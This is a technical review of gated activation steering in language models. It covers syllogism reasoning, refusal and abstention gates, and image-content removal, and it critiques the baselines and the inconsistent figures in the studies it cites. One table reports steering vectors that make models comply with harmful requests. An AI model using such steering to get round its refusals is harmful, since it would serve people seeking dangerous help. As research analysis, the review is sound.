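| | Others | 60.12 | 80.62 | 71.62 | 69.36 | 55.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 58.87 | 91.69 | 87.41 | 51.24 | 61.89 |
| | Others | 57.62 | 82.66 | 77.00 | 51.20 | 56.68 |

Steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 cases but never beat the probe. It fell short of the probe by as little as 0.04 points, for Qwen with centroid steering in English, and as much as 40 points, for Llama with the feed-forward variant. Taken at face value, these figures mean that someone who wanted correct verdicts on syllogisms would have done better to use the probe's answers than the model's. Maraia and colleagues compare steering only with the unsteered model, and they use the probe's accuracy to explain why the method works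 less well outside English.

### Figures that don't fit together

They also report steering efficiency, which for centroid steering in English is 100% in all four models. In the accuracy formula, an efficiency of 1 leaves

A_s = A_g + (1 − c)(1 − A_g)

The steered model is then right wherever the probe is right, so its accuracy can't be lower than the probe's. Qwen's 97.30% fits, within rounding error, if the error-copy rate c is 1, meaning that the model gives the probe's answer on practically every problem. Mistral, Llama and Gemma, however, score 0.8, 4.3 and 7.7 points below their probes. Gemma's 89.63% would require a c of about 3.9, and a rate can't exceed 1. The same conflict appears in the other languages. Gemma's efficiency of 97.25% and probe accuracy of 91.67% there imply at least 89.1% correct answers, but the reported figure is 82.30%.

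The discrepancy may come from unusable output. Maraia and colleagues searched the generated text for the words "valid" and "invalid", and an answer with neither could have counted as wrong in the accuracy figures but been left out of the efficiency figures. The probe accuracies could also come from a different run or a different split of the data. Weighting is a less likely cause. The steered accuracy is the mean over the four categories of problem, while the probe's may be a simple share of all problems. But Gemma's probe is wrong on 2.63% of problems, and for that to become a mean error of 10.37%, all of its mistakes would have to fall in one category that contained only about 6% of the test set. The English efficiency figures also include reworded syllogisms as well as the originals, but this can't be the reason, because an average of 100% means 100% on both sets.

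The comparison with the probe depends on why the efficiency and accuracy figures disagree. If the efficiency figures are right and cover the same problems, centroid steering did at least as well as the probe in English, and the table overstates the probe's lead. If the accuracy figures are right, steering lost several points in two of the four models. Neither set shows that steering added anything to the probe.

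The results for the learned variants are slightly more compatible with the model sometimes overruling the probe. For Qwen with the feed-forward variant in English, the formula implies that the model overruled the probe on about half of the probe's mistakes and on 2% of the problems the probe got right. But the same calculation gives impossible results elsewhere. For Mistral outside English, an efficiency of 48.14% limits accuracy to 58.2%, even if the model corrects every mistake the probe makes, but the reported accuracy is 69.36%. Only 5 of the 24 combinations satisfy the formula, so the implied corrections for Qwen are weak evidence. Maraia and colleagues don't report how often the steered model and the probe agree on the same problems, which would settle whether the model overrules the probe.

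### Amplifying an ability or passing on a label

Maraia and colleagues describe their methods as "amplifiers of a latent reasoning ability". In their view, steering can't create a representation of validity, so it only works where the model already has one, and the gate's accuracy limits the result. They find that valid and invalid arguments form visibly separate clusters in the activations, and the probe can easily tell them apart, with 92 to 97% accuracy in English.

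Llama is the best test of this view. The probe classifies validity correctly from Llama's activations 91.69% of the time, but the model itself answers only 58.87% of the problems correctly. The learned variants try to make the model treat a worded syllogism as it would an abstract one, so they depend on how well the model handles abstract problems. Even when the probe is right, the feed-forward variant produces a correct answer in Llama only 47% of the time and the rotational variant 36%, and Maraia and colleagues note that the unsteered model handles abstract syllogisms poorly too. Centroid steering, which overwrites the activation with a class average, raises Llama's accuracy to 87.41%. So steering works in Llama when it passes on the probe's prediction, but not when it relies on the model's own reasoning.

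In Qwen, all three methods score within half a point of the probe, which fits either of two interpretations. The learned variants might draw on Qwen's ability to reason abstractly. Or, because the probe chooses which network to apply, they might mark the activation as "valid" or "invalid" as effectively as a centroid does.

Maraia and colleagues also tested rewordings such as "Planets are in no way stars" for "No planets are stars". Centroid-steered accuracy in English fell from 97.30% to 88.65% for Qwen, from 92.45% to 86.88% for Mistral, from 87.41% to 83.12% for Llama and from 89.63% to 83.63% for Gemma. (An appendix table repeats Gemma's reworded scores as its averages over ten languages, but the listed languages average 83.03%, so the error is probably in the averages.) They conclude that the interventions capture logical structure, because steering still helps a great deal. But efficiency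 stayed at 100% on the reworded problems, so if that figure is reliable, the entire drop comes from the probe. For Qwen, the probe could have been right on at most 88.65% of them, a loss of almost nine points that would not occur if it read only logical form.

The results in other languages show that steering can lower accuracy when the probe is worse than the model. Centroid steering raised Mistral's accuracy from 59.99% to 85.16% in Spanish, but lowered it from 61.47% to 57.23% in Bengali and from 58.58% to 49.61% in Telugu. Its efficiency outside English averaged 97%, and Maraia and colleagues attribute the poor results to the English-trained probe. Their explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering amplifies the model's ability, because an amplified ability should survive at least some of the gate's mistakes.

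To check whether steering damaged the models' language ability, they ran the steered models on Wikipedia articles, once steering towards "valid" and once towards "invalid". Centroid steering raised perplexity in English by 2 to 4%, while the feed-forward variant raised it by 14 to 48%. They take this as evidence that steering adjusts reasoning and leaves language intact. The centroid figure is surprisingly low for a method that discards the whole activation. If it did so at every word, the model could hardly predict text, so it probably replaced the activation at very few positions in each article. That would have little effect on an average over all the words. Low perplexity also doesn't show whether steering amplified an ability or passed on a label, because printing the probe's answer wouldn't change the model's perplexity.

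### Gains without a gate

Static steering is a useful comparison because it adds the same vector to every input, so any difference between answers must come from the model. Llama 3.2 1B gained 15 points this way, as many as Llama 3.2 3B gained from K-CAST, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 7. A hidden classifier can't explain these gains, but they needn't reflect a deep change in reasoning, because the vector may only offset a bias towards one answer. Adding a constant to the final logits might do the same, but Valentino and colleagues don't test this.

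Bertolazzi and colleagues built a fixed vector aimed directly at the content effect. They asked ten Qwen and Gemma models to judge whether syllogisms were valid and, in a separate task, whether conclusions were true in the real world. For each task, they computed a difference-of-means vector between the model's two answers. In the late layers, the validity and plausibility vectors pointed in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 in the two main models (1 would mean identical directions). Vectors for harmlessness and for relations between categories had little in common with the validity vector. Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the validity and plausibility vectors were more similar. In some late layers, steering with the plausibility vector against the model's original answer also reversed most of its validity verdicts.

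These results suggest that a bias might keep a correct answer out of the output because the model represents validity in a direction that overlaps with plausibility. They also show that a vector can change the model's judgment of validity without having anything to do with logic. A gate that predicted validity could probably have raised accuracy even by steering with the plausibility vector.

To remove the overlap, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations over all problems in each task and subtracted the plausibility average from the validity average. They added 1.5 times this difference at one layer on every problem. The method uses no gate, and computing the vector requires no validity labels. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the content effect, by their own measure, fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy barely changed, from 81.62% to 82.21%. In Qwen 3 14B, the content effect fell from 0.213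 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%.

The second result would be the best evidence here that a correct answer was present and a bias suppressed it, since a fixed vector can't tell the model which arguments are valid. There are two reasons for caution. The researchers chose the layer by comparing accuracy and content effect across layers, and they mention no separate data for this choice. They also list the same accuracy, 96.70%, for the same model when it reasons in writing, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. Qwen 2.5 32B is the safer example, and steering it spread the mistakes more evenly but didn't make them much less frequent.

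Prompting the models to think step by step was at least as effective. Qwen 2.5 32B rose to 94.60%, and all ten models reached at least 89%. This method requires no labels or activations. The results show that the models can solve most of these problems when they write out their reasoning, but not that their activations already contained the solution before they started writing.

### Hiding the gate inside the vector

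A later method appears to have no gate but still learns to predict validity. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) trained one small network per layer, called an Abstractor, to turn the activation for a worded syllogism into one typical of abstract syllogisms. Each Abstractor handles both valid and invalid arguments, with no separate probe to choose between them. The model reads the problem twice, first to compute the target activation and then to blend it in, with a strength that increases from the start of the syllogism to its end.

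Validity labels enter through the training. For each worded syllogism, the training procedure selects an abstract one with the same validity that the model had judged correctly, and another with the opposite validity. The loss rewards the network for producing an activation close to the first and penalises it for coming too close to the second:

L = L_attract + 0.75 L_repel + L_magnitude

The magnitude term matches the length of the vector. To do well, the network must distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones, because it has to move each towards the activations of abstract problems with the same validity. The paper describes the Abstractor as routing activations "implicitly". In effect, the Abstractor combines a gate that predicts the answer and a steering vector in one network, and nobody has measured how accurately it classifies.

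The main score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the belief bias, the gap in accuracy between problems where logic and believability agree and those where they conflict. Across six models, the average score in English rose from 58.1 to 97.0. Although the Abstractors were trained only on English, the score also rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six languages with plenty of training text, such as French and Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

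If steering only made a model treat worded problems like abstract ones, its accuracy should not exceed its unsteered accuracy on abstract problems, which the paper calls an upper bound. In English, all six steered models exceeded that bound, by 4 to 17%. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, was right on 83.27% of the abstract problems without steering and about 96% of the worded ones with it. Maraia and colleagues attribute the excess to reduced noise, but the labels are a more obvious source. When the model had misjudged the abstract version of a training problem, the procedure replaced it with another problem of the same validity that the model had judged correctly, so the Abstractor learned from a corrected version of the model's reasoning.

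They also built a version with separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments. When they used the true label to choose between them, accuracy was close to 100% for all models in the languages with plenty of training text. If a probe made the choice instead, accuracy would be limited to the probe's own, which was about 95% in English, and they call this a "hard upper bound" for a gated design. The single-network version reached about 96% in Qwen 2.5 7B, 97% in Mistral 7B and 98% in Gemma 2 9B, slightly more than a separately trained classifier. The lead is too small to be strong evidence, because the two used different splits of the data and the linear probes in the earlier study had already reached 97% for Qwen and Gemma. A fairer baseline would be the Abstractor's own classification, found by checking whether its output is closer to the abstract activations for valid or for invalid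 arguments.

Fine-tuning, which trains some additional weights on the same kind of labelled problems, gave similar results to steering. On one of the three splits, the English scores for fine-tuning and steering were 98.57 and 94.99 for Qwen, 98.78 and 98.25 for Gemma, and 88.09 and 94.77 for Mistral. Prompting these smaller models to reason step by step did much worse, with scores of 81.65, 69.92 and 34.25 respectively. Unlike the prompts, fine-tuning and steering both learned from validity labels.

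## Gates that decide when a model refuses or abstains

Steering can also make a model refuse a harmful request or abstain from a question it can't answer. The model then writes a sentence or a paragraph, rather than the single word a syllogism needed. But most studies score only whether the model refused or abstained, so a gate that recognises the right inputs could get the same score without steering, by returning a stock sentence such as "I can't help with that".

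### The fixed-reply baseline

A fixed-reply baseline keeps the gate and drops the steering. If the gate fires, the program returns a stock refusal. Otherwise, it returns the model's ordinary output. Suppose the model alone would answer everything, and the gate flags 90 of 100 harmful requests and mistakenly flags 10 of 100 harmless ones. The baseline refuses exactly the flagged requests, while a steered model may still answer some of them. If the steered model refuses 80% of the flagged harmful requests and 30% of the flagged harmless ones, it refuses 72 harmful requests and 3 harmless ones.

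In general, let t and f be the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the gate flags, and s and r the shares of those flagged requests that the steered model refuses. Compared with the fixed reply, steering loses t(1 − s) of the correct refusals and avoids f(1 − r) of the mistaken ones. With an on/off gate, steering can never refuse more harmful requests than the fixed reply, so any advantage has to come from overriding the gate's mistakes, as on a yes/no task. A stricter gate also reduces mistaken refusals, so a fair comparison holds them equal. In the example, this means raising the gate's threshold until it flags only 3 harmless requests, then checking whether it still flags 72 harmful ones.

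A stock refusal can't explain what is wrong with a request or help with the harmless part of it. In a longer conversation, the model also has to continue from a refusal that it didn't write. Steering might avoid these problems, but a refusal rate doesn't measure whether it does. As a simple alternative to steering, the gate could trigger a written instruction to decline and explain why.

In CAST, Lee and colleagues' refusal method, the gate compares the activation with a condition vector for one kind of request. If the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold, CAST adds a refusal vector at selected layers in every forward pass. Choosing the other side would make the model refuse everything except that kind of request. As *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes, a refusal vector is commonly the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it obeys.

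Lee and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to these settings, and that an imperfect refusal vector can produce inconsistent refusals even when the condition check is right. A fixed reply would avoid this inconsistency. With a refusal vector, the overall refusal rate mixes the vector's mistakes with those of the condition check. Lee and colleagues leave a closer analysis of how the two interact to future studies.

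### Unsolvable mathematics problems

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to stop models from inventing answers to unsolvable problems. They used a benchmark of 313 solvable problems and 1,102 altered versions that lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. When one problem required the two letters on a licence plate to be both different and the same, Llama 3.1 8B answered that there were 1,170 such plates.

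Xiros and colleagues trained two linear probes on activations from the models' written solutions. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether the problem is unsolvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model treats it as unsolvable. On the licence-plate problem, the first probe correctly predicted that the problem was unsolvable, and the second predicted that the model would try to solve it. They interpret such cases as knowledge that the model fails to express. However, they trained the first probe on the true labels, so its success doesn't show that the model itself uses this information.

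They steered by adding one of the two probe directions, or a combination of both, to the activation at each token. Without a gate, high steering strengths raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's abstention rate on solvable problems from 0.01 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe gave a probability above 0.5 prevented most of this increase, while abstention on unsolvable problems still rose.

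In the worked examples, a positive probe score means "unsolvable", so the gate pushes towards abstention where it predicts that abstention is correct. This makes it an answer-reading gate, although the study describes these tokens as ones where the model shows "latent solving capacity", which sounds as if the gate fires on problems that the model can solve.

It is unclear how good this gate is. Xiros and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, meaning that a random unsolvable example gets a higher score than a random solvable one 79% of the time. That is only moderately good, since guessing would give 50%. They don't say how often the 0.5 threshold gives the right decision. About 81% of the training data came from unsolvable problems. Unless they corrected for this, a probe that had learned nothing would output about 0.81 for every example, and the gate would never close.

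The results on solvable problems may be good partly because the probe was trained on many of the same problems. The steering test used 280 solvable samples, but the benchmark has only 313 solvable problems, and about five-sixths of the probe data went into training. If the samples were all different problems, more than 200 of them must have been in the probe's training set.

Xiros and colleagues don't compare steering with a fixed reply, which would need a rule for turning many token-level predictions into one decision. A fixed reply would very likely have done better in two of their models, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering changed these models' activations as intended but had no detectable effect on how often they abstained, with or without the gate. Gemma's knowledge probe had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly higher than that of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so steering failed even though the information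 was available.

The choice of direction may be part of the reason, because a good probe can be a weak steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probes for truthfulness, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. In Gemma 3 12B, the difference of means steered well even though it barely detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.60).

A fixed reply couldn't point out that the two letters must be both different and the same. A steered model might, but Xiros and colleagues count abstentions without checking whether the model identifies the flaw. They also found a simpler remedy, which was to mention in the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable. Every model then abstained more on unsolvable problems and only slightly more on solvable ones.

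### Saying "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker tested gated abstention on 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, on topics such as films, books and capital cities. The prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each of three models gave one regular answer and five randomly sampled answers per question. The probe read the activation just before the answer and predicted whether none of the six answers would be correct. In 68 to 92% of the training examples with that label, the model's regular answer was already an abstention, so the probe largely learned to recognise questions that the model would decline anyway.

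The steering vector was the difference of means for the same labels. The gate fired when the probe's score exceeded the 90th percentile of its scores on correctly answered questions. A second gate needed no probe and fired when the model's probabilities for the first answer token had unusually high entropy.

For each method, the table gives the percentage of "uncertain errors" that became abstentions, then the percentage of correct answers that did. An uncertain error is a wrong answer that the model repeated in at most two of the five samples, with no correct answer among the six answers. The last row is an estimate based on the published share of uncertain errors that the entropy gate flags. The gate's threshold implies a loss of about 10% of correct answers.

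| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, no gate | 44.4 / 7.5 | 30.1 / 3.0 | 18.3 / 0.8 |
| Steering, probe gate | 28.9 / 2.5 | 25.2 / 0.8 | 17.4 / 0.6 |
| Steering, entropy gate | 40.0 / 3.4 | 22.8 / 1.3 | 18.0 / 0.6 |
| Fixed reply, entropy gate | 78 / about 10 | 63 / about 10 | 88 / about 10 |

Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a gate should keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers as ungated steering. The probe gate met this standard only in Qwen. In Llama it kept just 65% of the gain. In Gemma it kept 95% but still lost too many correct answers, although the comparison there is between four lost answers and five. In all three models, the probe gate converted more uncertain errors than weaker ungated steering that lost the same number of correct answers. The weaker steering converted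 24.9% of these errors in Llama, 12.2% in Qwen and 15.0% in Gemma.

They didn't test a fixed reply, but according to the estimate, it would catch far more errors and lose more correct answers. It would also catch 22 to 41% of the "confident errors", which the model repeated in at least four samples, while even ungated steering converted only 2 to 5% of them.

The steered models abstained more often when the entropy gate flagged an uncertain error than when it flagged a correct answer. The rates were about 51% and 34% for Llama, 36% and 13% for Qwen, and 20% and 6% for Gemma. The models' own leanings thus corrected some of the gate's mistakes, as one would expect if steering acts as a weighted vote.

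A stricter gate with a fixed reply might work as well as steering. One could test this by raising the entropy threshold until the fixed reply lost only 3.4% of Llama's correct answers, then checking whether it still caught 40% of the uncertain errors. Replacing steering with the fixed reply would lose few corrections, since steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. Where one of the samples had been correct, steering corrected 11% of the wrong answers in Llama and 3% in the other two models, while steering in a random direction corrected 6 to 9%.

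### Choosing "Unanswerable" from a list

In multiple-choice tests, a model abstains by picking one letter, so a fixed reply loses no wording or explanation. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used such tests with LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images. They steered it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of 32,768. They added the directions of three features that are active when the model abstains and subtracted those of three that are active when it answers.

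The gate averages the activity u of the three abstention features at the end of the prompt and sets the steering strength to a fraction g of the maximum:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − τ)/T))

τ is the midpoint between the average u for abstention examples and the average for answered ones, and T is a quarter of the distance between them. An input with the average abstention value therefore gets 88% of the full steering strength, and one with the average answered value gets 12%. Hasanov and colleagues chose the features from examples that the unsteered model handled correctly. The gate thus detects an existing tendency to abstain, and the steering strengthens it.

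On UNK-VQA, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, steering raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered it on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. The main score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, rose from 35.2 to 38.7. Steering with randomly chosen features raised it only to 35.6.

But a much simpler method came close to gated steering. Hasanov and colleagues added a constant to the logit of the "Unanswerable" option on every question, with no gate and no steering vector. This method scored 36.3 in their main comparison, but 38.0 with the best constant they tested. Picking the constant after seeing the results slightly overstates the method's performance, but it puts the method less than a point behind steering. They didn't try multiplying the constant by g, which would have shown whether the gate needs a steering vector.

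Changing the option's wording had a similar effect. When the option read "The image does not provide enough information", the unsteered model was right on 32.9% of answerable and 46.1% of unanswerable questions. With steering, the accuracies were 25.6% and 63.0%. The paper reports harmonic means of 34.8 without steering and 38.4 with it, but these accuracies give 38.4 and 36.4. If the accuracies are right, steering lowered the score under this wording.

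The study does include baselines that give fixed replies, but with other gates. They replace the model's answer with an abstention whenever a measure of confidence is low. On UNK-VQA, the best baseline asks the model whether its own answer is correct, and it scored 37.3. MM-UPD gives credit only if the model answers a question and also abstains on its unanswerable counterpart. On that benchmark, the best confidence measures averaged 48.1% and steering averaged 44.4%. Steering was ahead, 77.6 to 76.1, on text-only mathematics problems with Qwen3.5-2B.

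Hasanov and colleagues measured how well u alone separates answerable from unanswerable questions, but they never used it to trigger an abstention directly, which would have been the fixed-reply baseline for their gate. Their ablations do not include a version with the gate switched off, so the gate's contribution is also unknown.

### Where a fixed reply is no substitute

A gate can't replace steering when the output should be a picture. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, steered the image generator Flux.1 to leave out unwanted content such as nudity. They computed the steering vectors from 135 pairs of prompts, such as "a girl on a beach" with and without the word "nudity" added, and trained a support vector machine (SVM), a type of linear classifier, on the same pairs. They multiplied the steering strength by about p/(1 − p), up to a limit of 20, where p is the SVM's probability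 that the concept is present. The multiplier is 1 when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.9.

On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, an automatic detector found 612 exposed body parts without steering. Steering the output of the attention step reduced the count to 230 without the SVM gate and 122 with it. Returning a blank image whenever the gate fired might well reduce the count further, but the user would get no picture. The gate supplies only the steering strength, which is too little information to specify a clothed figure on a beach, so the content of the new image has to come from the generator.

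The evidence on whether steering preserves image quality is mixed. Konovalova and colleagues measured quality on 5,000 ordinary captions with FID, a distance between sets of images on which lower is better. Their main version, which steers the output of whole blocks, had 105 to 124 detections and left FID almost unchanged, at 31.8 to 31.9 compared with 31.63 for the unsteered model. In the comparison with and without the SVM gate, however, FID was 68.72 with the gate and 71.09 without it, both more than twice the unsteered value. Another table in the paper lists an FID of 33.9 for what appears to be the same gated version, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

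Ordinary captions also provide little evidence about the images that steering is supposed to change. A smaller test examined those images more directly. Even at the strongest setting, steering often failed to remove glasses, which two annotators saw in 52.2% of the images, down from 93.2%. The images still matched their prompts, and an automatic score for that match rose slightly, from 30.74 to 31.30.

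The gate can make the steering up to 20 times stronger, so the drop from 230 to 122 detections may come partly from added strength rather than from the gate's predictions. Konovalova and colleagues argue that strength can't be the whole explanation, because image quality also improved slightly. An ungated run at the gate's average strength would test this directly.

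## Experiments that change the steering direction and keep the gate

Replacing the steering vector with a random one, while keeping the gate unchanged, can show how much the vector's direction contributes. If the random vector works as well as the original, the direction contributes little. If it works less well, the direction matters, though possibly for a trivial reason.

In the linear account, a steering vector moves the margin between "yes" and "no" in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two answers' output vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and that difference is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If the real vector has a similarity of 0.3, a random vector of the same length moves the margin about 19 times less. In the spam example, the random vector would leave the model near its unsteered 60 correct answers, so a real vector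 that only carried the gate's prediction to the output would still beat it. Beating a random vector is therefore weak evidence against the view that the method is just a classifier.

Making the random vector longer makes its sign a problem. About half of all random vectors push the model towards "no" rather than "yes", and a gate that adds one of these whenever it predicts spam will steer the model towards the wrong answer. If the push determined every output, a gate that was right on 90 out of 100 messages would produce only 10 correct answers. A few labelled examples would be enough to detect the mistake, and reversing the sign would bring the random vector's score up to 90 as well, unless it garbled the output first. The result therefore depends on whether the experimenter tunes the random vector as carefully as the real one.

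### Learned strengths and random directions

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, by Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, varies the direction and the strength separately. Their method, CLAS, steers at every token after every layer. For each layer, it learns a "sensing vector" c and sets the strength for an activation h to c·h plus a constant.

They tested it on 11 tasks in which a model had to do something the prompt didn't ask for. Examples are writing a program in C++ when the prompt names no language, translating a quotation into both Chinese and French, and reasoning step by step when the prompt demands only the final answer.

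For each task, they trained a nonlinear probe, usually on 200 prompts, half of which contained the concept (typically the missing instruction). The steering vector is the direction along which the probe's output changes most. They then froze this vector and trained the sensing vectors on ten prompts without the instruction, each paired with a completion that showed the desired behaviour. Training adjusted the strengths to make the steered model more likely to produce those completions. They used ten more pairs to decide when to stop training.

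For comparison, they steered with one fixed strength for all layers and tokens, choosing the best of 20 values by scoring the model's answers. They also repeated both versions with random vectors. The scores for Qwen 2.5 7B are out of 100 and averaged over the 11 tasks, with 50 test prompts per task.

| | Fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 32.0 | 72.4 |
| Probe-derived direction | 65.1 | 86.5 |

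The unsteered model averaged 31.8, so a random vector at a fixed strength had almost no effect. Random vectors with learned strengths gained 40 points and outscored probe-derived vectors with a fixed strength.

### Dividing the credit

The gains from the probe-derived direction and from learned strengths partly overlap, so each adds less when the other is already in use. Replacing the random direction with the probe-derived one adds 33.1 points at a fixed strength, but only 14.1 with learned strengths. Learning the strengths adds 40.4 points with a random direction, but only 21.4 with the probe-derived one.

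A Shapley share, a device from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over both orders of adding it:

direction: (33.1 + 14.1)/2 = 23.6 points

strength: (40.4 + 21.4)/2 = 30.9 points

The shares add up to the full gain of 54.5 points. The learned strength accounts for the larger share in Qwen but the smaller share in all three Llama models.

| Model | Random, fixed | Probe-derived, fixed | Random, learned | Probe-derived, learned | Direction's share | Strength's share |
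|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.0 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 86.5 | 23.6 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.6 | 74.4 | 65.6 | 88.0 | 30.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 73.8 | 63.1 | 83.6 | 34.8 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.9 | 51.3 | 46.5 | 58.9 | 20.4 | 15.6 |

The difference between the two shares equals the difference between the two mixed conditions. For Qwen, both differences are 7.3 (30.9 − 23.6 and 72.4 − 65.1). So which part appears more important depends entirely on how well a random direction with learned strengths performs compared with a probe-derived direction at a fixed strength. The performance of each depends on choices the experimenter makes.

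The shares depend partly on the substitute direction. Hsu and colleagues also steered along a single coordinate of the activation, the same one at every layer. In Qwen, this scored 29.0 with a fixed strength and 64.0 with learned strengths. If this direction replaces the random vector as the baseline, the direction's share rises to 29.3 points and the strength's falls to 28.2, so the direction's share becomes the larger of the two.

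How the fixed strength is chosen matters just as much. Hsu and colleagues selected the one in the table by scoring finished answers, while CLAS learns from example completions. They also trained fixed strengths on the same completions, one for each layer. With probe-derived directions, these scored only 54.3 in Qwen and 50.8 in Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama score is 14.8 points below that of a random direction with learned strengths, so against this baseline the learned strengths would account for the larger share of the gain in that model too. Hsu and colleagues think selection by scores works better because many different answers can earn full marks, whereas training on completions rewards particular wordings.

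If parts were removed instead of replaced, the vector and the strength would always get equal Shapley shares, because neither has any effect without the other. Each would get half of Qwen's improvement over the unsteered model, or 27.3 points. A Shapley share therefore measures how much better a part is than a particular substitute, and doesn't show in absolute terms how much of the method's success is due to the vector.

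The averages also combine two very different groups of tasks. The next table gives the gain from steering with learned strengths over the unsteered model, averaged over the four models and rounded to whole points.

| Task | Probe-derived direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid repeating the answer | 89 | 90 |
| Write C++ | 62 | 62 |
| Answer correctly when told not to | 57 | 56 |
| Reason step by step | 52 | 50 |
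| Translate into Chinese and French | 47 | 56 |
| Refuse toxic requests | 34 | 32 |
| Rewrite a negative review positively | 77 | 37 |
| Comply with harmful requests | 72 | 27 |
| Use ornate vocabulary | 70 | 7 |
| Summarise in the first person | 33 | 6 |
| Follow instructions without a chat format | 22 | 2 |

On the first six tasks, random directions did as well as probe-derived ones. On the other five, random directions gained 16 points on average and probe-derived directions gained 55. Hsu and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that several of the first six tasks require a decision near the start, such as which language to write in, and the model can then continue on its own. Ornate vocabulary, by contrast, has to be kept up throughout the answer.

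The choice of direction also affected the side effects. They steered towards step-by-step reasoning and then tested all 11 tasks with the proper instructions in the prompts. Random directions lowered the average score by 11 to 13 points in the four models, while the change with probe-derived directions ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 7. The pattern was less consistent for the other two target behaviours. After steering towards refusal, for example, Llama 3.1 70B lost 30 points with the probe-derived direction and 10 with a random one.

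### What the sensing vector learns

CLAS learns the sensing vectors after the direction is chosen, so each random direction gets strengths trained to suit it. The gate therefore isn't strictly fixed, as it would be if a random vector were swapped in without retraining the strengths.

The training also makes CLAS more like fine-tuning than like a gate that has learned a label. Apart from the constant, the steered activation is

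h′ = h + (c·h)v = (I + vcᵀ)h

which has the same effect as multiplying every activation by a slightly altered identity matrix. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, likewise adds the product of two small matrices to a model's weights, but it learns both of them. CLAS with a random direction learns one vector and leaves the other as it was drawn. In Llama 3.1 8B, it still trains 131,104 numbers (32 layers with 4,097 each). Hsu and colleagues tested the smallest version of LoRA on the same ten examples, and in Qwen it averaged 71.7, almost the same as the 72.4 for CLAS with random directions. The success of random directions in CLAS is therefore less surprising than it looks, since a training procedure that can adjust thousands of numbers per layer can put an arbitrary direction to use.

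Most of the tasks also have no label that would give a gate the answer, since a single bit can't determine a C++ program or a translation. The multiple-choice task does have correct answers, but a sensing vector can't learn the answers to 50 unrelated general-knowledge questions from ten examples. The original prompt told Qwen to answer incorrectly, and it was right 32% of the time. When the prompt asked for correct answers, Qwen was right 92% of the time without any steering. The sensing vectors probably learned to override the instruction to answer incorrectly, and the facts came from Qwen itself.

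Written instructions generally worked about as well as CLAS. On the ten tasks other than compliance with harmful requests, Qwen averaged 86.8 with the right instruction in the prompt and 86.3 with CLAS. So the model could already do these tasks, and steering mainly had to indicate which one to do.

The refusal task comes closest to having a label, since the training completion for every toxic request was the same stock refusal. Changing the direction made a difference of only two points when the strengths were learned. At a fixed strength, the difference was 28 points, with a gain of 34 for the probe-derived direction and 6 for a random one.

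A steering strength that varies from token to token can carry a good deal of information. In a further experiment, Hsu and colleagues asked the models to return two edited versions of a text and an exact copy, all in one structured output. CLAS used one sentiment vector per layer, which limited the kind of change it could make, but its learned strengths made the first version negative and the second positive, and left the copy nearly unchanged. No fixed strength could do this, because its sign is the same throughout the output.

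### A strength set by a probe

DSAS (dynamically scaled activation steering), by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, is closer to the gates in the rest of this literature. It scales the steering strength at each layer by a probe's probability. Hsu and colleagues tested it with the same steering vectors as CLAS. Across four models and three ways of building the vector, it scored higher than a fixed strength in five cases, lower in six and the same in one, and averaged 0.4 points lower.

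They conclude that adaptive steering doesn't help much by itself. They attribute this to DSAS scaling all layers by one common factor, although activations differ in size from layer to layer, and to the probe learning when to steer but not which strength works best. The choice of test prompts may be a more important reason. They trained the probes to separate each task's prompts from neutral ones, but tested almost entirely on prompts that needed steering. A perfect probe would output close to 1 almost every time, so the steering strength would be effectively fixed.

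Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested DSAS on a problem where steering selectively could help. They trained the probes on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, then measured toxicity on one set of prompts and general ability on others. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity the most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU exam questions by more than 3%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, difference-of-means steering reduced toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2% without the gate and to 9.8% with it. Because the gate left neutral text mostly unchanged, they could steer toxic text more strongly within those limits.

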